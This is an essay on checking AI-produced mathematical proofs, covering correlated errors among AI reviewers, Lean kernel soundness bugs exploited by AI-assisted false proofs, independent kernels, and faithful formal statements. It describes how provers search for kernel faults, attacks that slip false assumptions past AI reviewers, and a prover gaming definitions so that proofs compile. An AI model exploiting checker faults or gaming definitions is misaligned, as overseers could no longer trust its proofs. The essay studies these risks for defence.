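Some engineers hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs.

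The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 130. As many as eight programs failed on the same input.

In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson examined why students' separately written programs failed on the same inputs. Some students had made the same logical error. Others had made different errors, in different parts of the program, that still caused failures on the same inputs because some special cases were hard to handle whichever approach a student took.

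Voting would still have removed most failures, because most inputs that caused any failure made only one program fail. The students also worked on a single small task, so the tenfold excess can't be used to estimate how correlated failures are in other programs. But engineers who multiply failure rates together have to show that the failures are independent in their case.

### AI reviewers that share mistakes

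AI reviewers have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same public text. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

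That 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it is not the ρ in the formula. For reviewers who only accept or reject a proof, the relevant measure is how often both are wrong. Shashwat Goel and colleagues came closer to ρ in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They took the agreement between two models, subtracted the agreement expected by chance given the models' accuracies, and divided by the maximum possible excess over chance. Two reviewers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions by chance. If they actually agree on 92.8%, the score is 10.8/18 = 0.6, the same as ρ in the first example.

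Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. A developer that replaces both its reviewers with better ones may therefore reduce m but raise ρ. Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions and tested models that are now old, so neither measures the correlation between today's reviewers on a long proof.

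*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, found similar uniformity in open-ended writing. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. This is a reason to doubt that AI reviewers from different companies will examine a proof differently, although the study did not test how models find errors.

Judging research that has no provably right answer is harder still. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experts had already judged, and asked them to choose the better of each pair. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. A model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test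 in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

A panel of such judges would be useful only if their errors were independent. If 13 judges who are each right 60% of the time vote independently, the majority is right 77% of the time, which equals the human estimate. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 60% of the time. When judges are below chance, independent voting lowers accuracy further. With 13 judges who are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 36% of the time.

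Correlation also makes errors look rarer than they are. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many bugs two inspectors have missed. Suppose that a set of papers contains 1,000 errors and two reviewers each find 900. If the reviewers are independent, they have 810 errors in common, and the method gives 900 × 900/810 = 1,000, the correct total. If their detections have a correlation of 0.6, they have 864 in common, and the estimate falls to 937.5. Together they have found 936, so the estimate implies that one or two errors remain when there are actually 64.

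The same deliberate tricks may also fool several reviewers. DeMillo and Lipton cite a May 2026 report by Juliet Meza for Apart Research on attacks that get unchecked code and false assumptions past Lean's auditing commands. According to the report's title, AI reviewers mostly miss these attacks.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Kernels give a clearer test of independence than AI reviewers do, because different people wrote several kernels in different programming languages, and programmers can trace each failure to a cause. In July 2026, two of these kernels accepted the same false proof.

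The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians have been unable to prove it for almost a century, and computers have found no exception. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

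Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator and chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof was invalid because it exploited a soundness bug, a fault that lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. Once a kernel accepts one contradiction, it can prove every statement, so the same trick would have "proved" the conjecture just as easily. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

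The fault was that the kernel did not check part of one complicated kind of definition. The part of Lean that translates what people type into a form the kernel can read does make this check, but a program can bypass it and send a definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested closing that route. De Moura called the idea misguided, since a dishonest prover could still avoid the check by writing Lean's compiled files directly or altering the computer's memory.

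### What the two kernels had in common

DeMillo and Lipton attribute nanoda's failure to "shared architectural blind spots" and cite a blog post by the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, but Paulson says only that nanoda had somehow not detected the error.

De Moura's account contradicts theirs. He reports two unrelated faults, both of which Kumar's proof exploited. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel omitted, but nanoda's older version omitted a different one. Jeremy Chen had reported that omission, and nanoda's current version had corrected it a week before Gopinathan's report. Lean's release notes of 28 July also state that nanoda did not have the kernel's bug (Lean, 2026).

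The shared-fault explanation does fit a third kernel. Lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for handling these definitions was ported from the official code. A user who ran both kernels would have seen both accept a proof that exploited the bug.

It is less clear why two unrelated faults came to light within about a week of each other. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence but cannot rule out that his AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner suggested that both came to light because models had become strong enough to find such bugs. If he is right, kernels that share no code can still fail together, because the same new model can search all of them for bugs.

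Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding a usable fault in any given kernel. It would find one in each of four separately written kernels only 0.16% of the time. For a stronger model with an 80% chance per kernel, the figure is 41%, even if the faults have nothing in common. The prover must also fit the faults into a single proof, which is harder, but Kumar's proof did this with two faults.

The formula for correlated misses does not cover a prover whose developer selects for acceptance by both kernels. An honest author who stumbles on a fault in one kernel is extremely unlikely to hit an unrelated fault in the other with the same proof, but such a prover searches for proofs that exploit faults in both. Separate kernels therefore protect much better against accidents than against search, and an out-of-date kernel with a published fault gives almost no protection against search.

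### The summer of 2026

The Collatz bug was one of several that people found in Lean that summer, mostly with the help of AI. DeMillo and Lipton quote the phrase "summer of Lean soundness bugs" from a post on Terence Tao's blog and credit it to Tao, but Thomas Hales wrote the post.

| Date in 2026 | Fault | Check that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs |
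| 28 July | Kernel bug behind the Collatz disproof | Nanoda, in its current version |
| By 1 August | More kernel bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with a model specialised in cybersecurity | Nanoda |
| 9 September | Mismatch between the definition of a text function and its compiled code | Lean's list of a proof's assumptions |

According to Lean's release notes, the first of these faults required hostile code to run in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The Collatz bug was worse because it also worked against Comparator. De Moura lists six fixes for the faults Selsam found.

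The September fault lay outside the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and used the fault to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. According to the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Lean's definition of one function and its compiled version gave different results for an extremely large number. The proof worked only if it relied on compiled code, and Lean lists that reliance as an extra assumption, so anyone who read the list could see that something was wrong.

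People found all these bugs by looking for them. Breitner wrote on 3 December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. This is reassuring about the proofs people have examined, but few people examine the millions of attempts models make in training.

### Whether a second kernel has ever caught an error

Two days after the fix, Paulson (2026) questioned in *Why is it all in the kernel?* whether independent checkers are worth the resources they require. Paulson developed Isabelle, another proof assistant, and admits that it has had soundness bugs too. Lean stores each proof as a complete object that another program can recheck, which takes a lot of memory. He compared keeping these objects to towing a spare car on a trailer, only to find that it won't start when the first car breaks down. He wrote that he knew of no case where an independent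 checker had found an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

De Moura wrote in *Who Watches the Provers?* (16 March 2026) that independent checkers had caught kernel errors. He reported in his August postmortem that the independent checker nanoda caught every kernel fault Selsam found.

Whether this answers Paulson depends on what counts as catching an error. Nanoda's results show that it would have stopped a false proof that used any of those faults. But Selsam was already looking for bugs, so the results are not evidence that Nanoda has ever stopped a false proof somebody was about to believe. Such a case would be rare even if second kernels worked perfectly, because until 2026 hardly anybody tried to get false proofs past a kernel. Their record of catching accidental errors is weak evidence of how useful they would be against a prover that searches for faults.

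Paulson's remedy is a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel contains rules for complicated kinds of definition, and the Collatz bug was in one of them. Isabelle and its relatives derive such definitions from a few basic principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in deriving them cannot produce a contradiction. He recommends the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone mainly concerned with soundness, or Candle, a version of HOL Light that has been proved correct.

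A smaller kernel reduces m, the chance that one checker fails, and a second kernel reduces the chance that both fail. Lean's users can have some of both benefits, but a second kernel needs the stored proofs that Paulson considers dead weight. Several kernels could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day only because Lean could export it as a file that they could all read.

### Kernels that differ in the right ways

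*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) lists three ways to prevent or correct mistakes in a proof assistant: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Testing helps least with soundness bugs, because these usually occur in situations the developer never thought to test. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, which had several outside checkers. Lean 4's developers added features to the kernel for speed, the old checkers stopped working with the new version, and some soundness bugs got into the kernel.

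Carneiro wrote lean4lean to restore an outside check. It is 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel but can check all of Mathlib. He wrote it in Lean so that people could prove things about it, though he acknowledged that Lean is not ideal for a truly independent checker because the checker then depends on Lean's own compiler. While trying to prove lean4lean correct, he found a soundness bug in the official kernel. His proof did not yet cover the kind of definition behind the Collatz bug, and de Moura thinks that finishing that part would have exposed the Collatz bug too.

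*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four more kernels that now come with Lean: nanoda, lean4lean, Breitner's con-leche, and con-ron, a Rust version of con-leche. A single command runs a proof through all four and through two versions of the official kernel, one of which stops if the computer's memory becomes corrupted.

Con-leche comes with a proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The proof also rules out ordinary programming mistakes in the kernel. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so in principle a bug in that kernel could have hidden a fault in con-leche. For that to happen, Claude would have had to hit such a bug, by accident or by searching for one. Checking the proof with nanoda as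 well would make this less likely.

The proof does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. DeMillo and Lipton press this point by citing Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert faults that nobody will find by reading the source code of the programs it compiles. They write that a mathematician who trusts Lean also has to trust the compiler, the operating system and everything beneath them.

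The usual answer is to use a second compiler. In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), David A. Wheeler proposed compiling a suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile the same source again. If the output is identical to the suspect compiler, a hidden fault would have to be in both compilers. Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche that Breitner made with AI, relies on similar reasoning. Breitner used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's. But con-leche and con-ron share an algorithm and a mathematical description of Lean's rules, so running both adds protection only against faults in the compilers and in the software that runs the programs.

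The same question of common ancestry applies to the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that collects kernels and tests them against known exploits. In slides from June, Lean's developers explain that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Arena. If these were copies of four designs, nine of each, a fault in one design could affect nine checkers, and the 36 verdicts would amount to only four independent checks. The Arena would be more useful to someone choosing a second kernel if it listed which code each one copied and who wrote its rules.

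The kernels' maintainers also overlap. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the official kernel, and Breitner reviews his changes and makes the same ones in con-leche. A misunderstanding about what a rule should be could enter both kernels this way. Con-leche's proof limits the danger, because Breitner has to repair it after each change and could not do so if the new rule allowed a contradiction. De Moura expects a proof of lean4lean's correctness within months, and Breitner has heard that AI has already completed the mathematical theory it needs. Carneiro designed the lean4lean proof separately, so it would be a better independent check on con-leche than con-ron is.

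### Choosing reviewers by how they differ

An English proof has no kernel to check it, so people and AI reviewers have to. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that reviewers from different developers are better than two copies of one model, but they also show that models from different developers can make the same mistakes. An organisation can measure this overlap by planting errors in proofs and counting how many each reviewer misses and how many both miss. Suppose it plants 200 errors and two reviewers miss 20 each. If 13 of those misses are shared, the correlation between their misses, ρ, is about 0.6. If only four are shared, ρ is about 0.1.

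A less accurate second reviewer may be the better choice if its misses are less correlated with the first reviewer's. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10% of errors, and one candidate for second reviewer also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.6 between their misses. Together they miss 6.4%. A weaker candidate that misses 20%, independently of the first reviewer, would lower the joint miss rate to 2%. A developer that always picks the two models with the best individual scores would choose the worse pair here.

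Reviewers that use different methods are more likely to be independent. A model that searches for counterexamples tests whether the theorem is true, while a model that reads line by line tests whether each step follows. A human specialist may find an error because it contradicts a paper she wrote. None of these methods replaces the others. The measured correlations apply only to the kinds of error that the organisation planted, and the correlation may be higher among proofs that a developer has already selected using a similar reviewer.

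### A machine big enough to check the proof

Even a well-built independent checker does not help someone who cannot run it. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Hales, the project produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who has been leading a human effort to formalise the same theorem, to look at the code. Buzzard recounts on Xena that he tried to compile it in a sandbox, an isolated area where hostile code cannot damage other files, but his computer quickly ran out of memory.

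Buzzard, an independent expert, told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic, which developed the prover, gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. Because Anthropic controlled the machine, it could in principle have controlled what he saw. Nothing suggests that it interfered, but ruling that out would require someone to repeat the check on a computer that Anthropic does not control.

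The problem will grow as proofs get longer. De Moura wrote in October that checking with external kernels does not yet scale to the largest projects. The formal proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem already exceeds 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. De Moura wants more compact export files and kernels that recheck only what has changed. Five weeks after he wrote, several external kernels checked the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, so the size they can handle is increasing.

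A machine like the one Buzzard used rents for roughly $10 an hour from a cloud provider, so even a week of checking would cost less than $2,000. Anthropic could have given that sum to Buzzard's university and let him choose the machine. A journal, a mathematical society or a software buyer could do the same, and the developer would then have no control over the hardware that checks its proof.

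## Whether the checked statement is the claim that was made

An independent kernel can check that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not whether that statement expresses the claim in the paper. This gap rarely causes trouble among human mathematicians, because authors and referees learned the same definitions from similar courses, and a referee who follows an argument will usually notice if it concerns the wrong objects.

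Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Number theorists know that a, b and c must be positive. On the Xena blog, Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but leaves this out. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the false statement as well-formed.

Anyone who tried to prove Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem would fail and look for the reason. But a prover asked to refute it could submit x = y = z = 0 as a counterexample, and every kernel would accept the disproof. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove causes the same problem, because the proof succeeds and nothing prompts anyone to recheck the statement.

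Lean's conventions can also cause such slips. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical textbook that defines a number as the smallest n for which a given equation has no solution in whole numbers. If the equation is x + y = n, every n has a solution, so the number does not exist. But Lean's library returns 0 as the smallest element of an empty set. A translation into Lean can therefore treat the missing number as 0, and Lean will accept theorems about it.

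People who formalise proofs by hand make similar mistakes. Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, bounds how densely spheres can fill a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, recall that Scharf noticed in 2017 that the formal statement lets the constant c depend on the packing, whereas the intended statement has one constant for all packings. The two statements differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant". The conjecture follows from either, since c/r vanishes as the ball grows, but the intended statement is stronger.

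### A counterexample that experts rewrote

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most experts expected the number to grow only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had found arrangements that exceed this number by a factor that grows as a power of n.

On the same day, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin posted what they called a "short, digested, human-verified version" of the argument. Kallel and El Louadi name these five, while Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture* counts nine outside mathematicians who commented in a companion piece. They traced the main ideas to earlier work in number theory. Sawin soon gave an explicit constant, and Gowers indicated he would recommend the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

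The mathematicians presumably saw the proof before the announcement and took more than a day to reach their verdict. The claim was also easy to state, since points and distances are familiar ideas. Still, they had to understand what the argument was about to rewrite it, so they checked its meaning along with its logic.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

OpenAI's ten August results came with Lean proofs instead. One of them concerns groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. Mathematicians can build a larger object, called a von Neumann algebra, from any group, and different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that a group satisfying two conditions never shares its algebra with a different group. The first condition, called ICC, requires each element x other than the identity to have infinitely many conjugates g·x·g⁻¹, where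 g runs through the group. The second, property (T), restricts how the group can act on certain infinite-dimensional spaces.

A counterexample to the conjecture is a pair of different groups that satisfy both conditions and have the same algebra. OpenAI announced an infinite family of such pairs. The groups in the basic pair are different because one has elements of order four and the other has none. An element has order four if its fourth power is the identity and no lower positive power is.

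A critique by J. L. Nielsen appeared within a day. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (梦晨, 2026) reports that Nielsen traced the 37,000 lines of Lean and argued that one of the groups satisfies neither condition. He objected that the lemmas about conjugates deal with a transformed version of the group and miss some elements of the original. He wrote both objections in Lean, and they compiled. He had not independently checked the other group.

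A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique, and commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. Kallel and El Louadi add that the critique seemed to be machine-generated, and that some people decided which side was right by asking language models. Writing four weeks after the announcement, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no qualified specialist who had read the formal statement and explained what it means.

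Lean had accepted code from both sides. If the two sides had proved opposite results about the same groups under the same definitions, Lean would contain a contradiction. So unless the kernel has a fault, the two sets of code must concern different objects, and only a reader can find out which ones Connes meant.

Kallel and El Louadi report that OpenAI's formal statement includes the ICC condition explicitly and defines it in the standard way. They still think the dispute depends on whether the supporting lemmas apply to the groups used, which an auditor could not settle from the statement alone. That seems wrong for a claim that such groups exist, because once a kernel accepts the proof, the groups in the code satisfy the conditions as the code defines them. If the accompanying manuscript describes different groups, the manuscript needs correcting, but the conjecture is still false.

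The definition of property (T) needs more careful checking by specialists. Lean sorts objects into levels called "universes" to avoid paradoxes, and OpenAI's version considers only spaces in the same universe as the group. Kallel and El Louadi leave it to experts to say whether this matters. The restriction looks harmless for a countable group. If a space in a higher universe violated the condition, the part generated by a single vector would violate it too, and that part is small enough to have a copy in the lowest universe.

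Other work has since made the case against the conjecture less dependent on OpenAI. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, built a different counterexample with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and had a draft ready by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. He keeps the ingredients of the two groups fixed and changes only how one part acts on the other. Lean checked selected parts of his argument. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalised mathematics, lists a conditional formalisation of the argument, which takes some results as assumptions.

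In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, dated 10 September, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten August results and found no confirmed substantive error in any principal result. Only one assessment covered the Connes chapter, and it was favourable. They concluded that Zhou's work confirms that the conjecture is false but does not reproduce OpenAI's infinite family.

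The auditors acknowledge that they did not reconstruct the ten proofs and that the assessments came from their own project. The result on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, in geometry, is only partly checked because one reviewer found some analytic steps too compressed to verify. The auditors also withdrew an objection to another chapter because a program that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success.

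MathWorld, an online reference work, now credits OpenAI with a counterexample to Connes's conjecture. Nielsen claims in an abstract that the conjecture remains open, and that abstract was still circulating on 13 September, three days after the audit, when theHigherGeometer (2026) posted it.

### Small files and private definitions

The amount of reading required does not explain why the Connes dispute lasted. Kallel and El Louadi measured the files in OpenAI's August release and found 20.6 megabytes of proofs. The statements, which OpenAI placed in twelve separate files, take up only 55.6 kilobytes, or about 0.26% of the total. The Connes statement is 223 lines long, which they call an afternoon's work for the right reader.

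Few people are qualified to check these statements, however. The twelve files contain 38 theorem statements and 218 custom definitions. A result about arranging points on spheres introduces 60 definitions for four theorems. A result about the closest vector problem, which underlies some encryption methods, introduces 40, including its own version of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The Connes file has 22. A reader has to compare each definition with its standard meaning, and for the Connes file this takes someone who knows von Neumann algebras and reads Lean fluently.

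Kallel and El Louadi think OpenAI should have used Mathlib's definitions wherever they existed. Their count of 218 definitions doesn't separate those Mathlib already had from those it lacked, so it is unclear how many OpenAI could have avoided.

OpenAI's records label the whole release "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents reviewed it. People may also have read the statements, but this is the main contrast with the May result, which named mathematicians publicly answered for. Two cases from one company cannot show that this difference caused the different outcomes, since the Connes statement is also much harder to understand.

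### Whether a machine could do the reading

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can perform this step, even in principle. They build on the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that a proof about a program cannot establish how a physical machine will behave. A program checking whether a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q can compare S only with another formal object, so somebody must first write Q formally, as S′. Then the same question arises about whether S′ expresses Q. The problem repeats until a person judges that a formal statement means what people had in mind.

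The argument shows that a kernel's guarantee cannot extend to meaning, but it does not follow that a person must read every statement, or that people judge statements better than models do. A specialist's approval of S does not prove that S states the intended claim. She has an error rate, as does a language model that reads the paper alongside the Lean code.

Researchers can measure those error rates on statements that people have already judged. In *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues introduced an automatic measure of how faithfully a formal statement translates an informal one. They found that it agrees closely with human judgment, and they published 3,752 annotated examples for testing such measures. Kallel and El Louadi object that a benchmark cannot certify the translation of a question nobody has yet translated. That is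 true, but human specialists have the same limit, since their past successes cannot certify their next judgment.

AI review of statements has sometimes failed badly. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the translations. Jack McCarthy looked at a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised, and could not find one formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent reported that the parts proved in the algebraic geometry book were the ones Mathlib already contained. 梦晨 mentions an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks that recorded 4,833 findings, including false statements and empty theorems. Models have improved since the spring, but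 nobody should assume without testing that they now read statements reliably.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that perfectly faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. Whether a definition makes sense can depend on whether an equation has solutions, and no program can decide that for all equations. This rules out a translator that handles every possible text. It has little bearing on ordinary papers, whose authors normally prove that the objects they define exist. Mathematicians have no general method for the hard cases either. A translator can also decline to translate a definition when it cannot establish that the object exists.

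### Lean code that proves something else

The Lean code published with a paper may not prove the paper's main theorem, though readers may assume that it does. Buzzard found that the code failed to do so for about 38 of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, or 13%. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main theorems. It published the code it had, and Buzzard suspects that some of the formalisations were unfinished.

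In other cases, the code states the theorem, but few people can confirm that it does. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write and review under human direction, according to Lean's website. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family.

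He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definitions had left out or distorted one of the groups, the list would be incomplete, the theorem false and a proof impossible. But a proof doesn't rule out definitions that are too broad. If someone had defined "sporadic" to cover every group missing from the other families, the theorem would be trivially true. An honest mistake of that kind is unlikely, but a system that writes both the definitions and the proof, and is rewarded when the proof compiles, could drift towards such a definition.

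The Navier–Stokes proof of September raises another problem, because its Lean code and written paper contain different arguments. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours and that the Lean version took another 17. The theorem covers only fluids driven by an outside force. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) explains that the versions without such a force, which most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem, remain open. Someone reading only a headline could easily miss this, although OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

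Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the Lean version needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the code replaces a bound on the effect of pressure with a different one and proves it by another method. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean theorem is correct and do not claim that the paper contains an error. They argue that the Lean proof does not establish that the paper's intermediate steps are correct.

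In one exercise, ChatGPT was given a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. Asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the result compiled. A system that revises its translation until Lean accepts it will repair an error or replace an argument without being asked.

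How much this matters depends on whether a reader needs the theorem or the lemma. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of the Navier–Stokes proof. That is reasonable for the final theorem, provided that its statement is right. The functions in the lemma have infinitely many derivatives, so requiring five extra derivatives instead of four doesn't affect the theorem. But a mathematician who wants to use the stronger version of the lemma, which requires only four, has to check it herself.

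Some authors now disclose such differences. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) states that its formal proof follows the written one only at some steps. *The Positive Defect Problem* states that its Lean library contains no Navier–Stokes object. Its checked theorems concern ordinary sequences and functions, and the fluid equations enter only through assumptions.

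### Making statements easier to check

The separate statement files in OpenAI's August release are a good first step. A developer puts the theorem in a short file, and Comparator confirms that the long proof establishes exactly that statement. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists a formal version of the unit distance counterexample with a short statement that uses only Mathlib, so readers can ignore the rest of the code. A short file helps much less if it depends on thousands of lines of new definitions.

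Shared definitions leave less of a formal statement for people to check. According to Hales, Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors. A definition that many people have used to prove expected results is far better tested than one written last week for a single theorem. It also predates the proof, as Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis predates Alpöge's November proof, so the prover could not have tailored it. Mathlib's definitions do not yet cover much of research mathematics. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Clay problem, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. A mistake in a shared definition would affect every theorem that uses it, but more people would be able to notice the error.

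Where new definitions are unavoidable, authors can test them. For example, a definition of property (T) should hold for groups known to have the property and fail for the group of integers, which lacks it. An AI prover can easily write many such tests, and a kernel can check them. A model could also look for a one-line proof or disproof of the main statement, which would have immediately exposed the flaw in Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem. Tests catch gross errors better than subtle ones, and somebody other than the prover's developer should choose them.

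Kallel and El Louadi propose that journals name the expert who reads the formal statement, credit the work and pay for it where they can. They also suggest labelling results by how far this work has gone:

1. A kernel has checked the proof.
2. The authors have also separated the statement for independent review.
3. A named expert in the subject has audited the statement.
4. Someone has also argued in print that it matches the informal claim.

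They put the August results at the second level and the unit distance result, in effect, at the fourth. If each of the ten August results took an expert three working days, the audits would cost $48,000 at $200 an hour, a modest sum for a large laboratory. Finding the experts would be harder than paying them, since a laboratory cannot quickly train another specialist in von Neumann algebras who reads Lean.

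Authors can make the expert's job easier by listing the differences themselves. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that matches the paper's results to their Lean versions and marks which ones the code proves as stated. For the others, it describes the change, such as a condition that requires degree 7 in the code but 5 in the paper. A reader who checked a few rows could also judge how careful the authors had been.

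Several formalisations of one claim can also help, if the statements as well as the proofs are written separately. The unit distance counterexample has more than one Lean proof, including the one plby published in *Erdos90*. Two proofs of the same statement protect against faults in the proofs but do not test whether the statement matches the claim. To test that, two groups would have to translate the claim separately and then prove in Lean that their statements are equivalent. Fetzer's argument leaves room for this, because the comparison is between two formal objects. If one group forgot to exclude zero from Fermat's Last Theorem and the other did not, the equivalence proof would fail and reveal the mistake. Two models trained on much the same text may make the same omission, so at least one translation should come from a person or from a group that works differently.

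### Claims with no formal statement

Most claims outside mathematics have no formal statement, and writing one can change the claim. A bank that wants software that never pays the same invoice twice has to define "the same invoice". If the specification, the formal description of what the software should do, forbids only two payments with the same invoice number, a supplier who reissues an invoice under a new number may be paid twice even though the proof is correct. A mathematician who reads Lean is no better able to find this error in the specification than the clerk who handles the invoices.

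In *FormalScience*, Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) observe that physics relies on specialised notation that current models struggle to formalise, and they keep a person in the loop. Even a perfect translation of a physical theory into Lean would not show whether the theory describes the world, which only experiments can test.

The argument for a claim like "this medicine is safe" or "this AI model will not help anyone build a weapon" may have formal parts, such as a calculation or a proof about one component. The rest depends on evidence and on what counts as safe. A verifier can check the formal parts with a kernel, but has to judge the rest by reading, as referees have always judged proofs.
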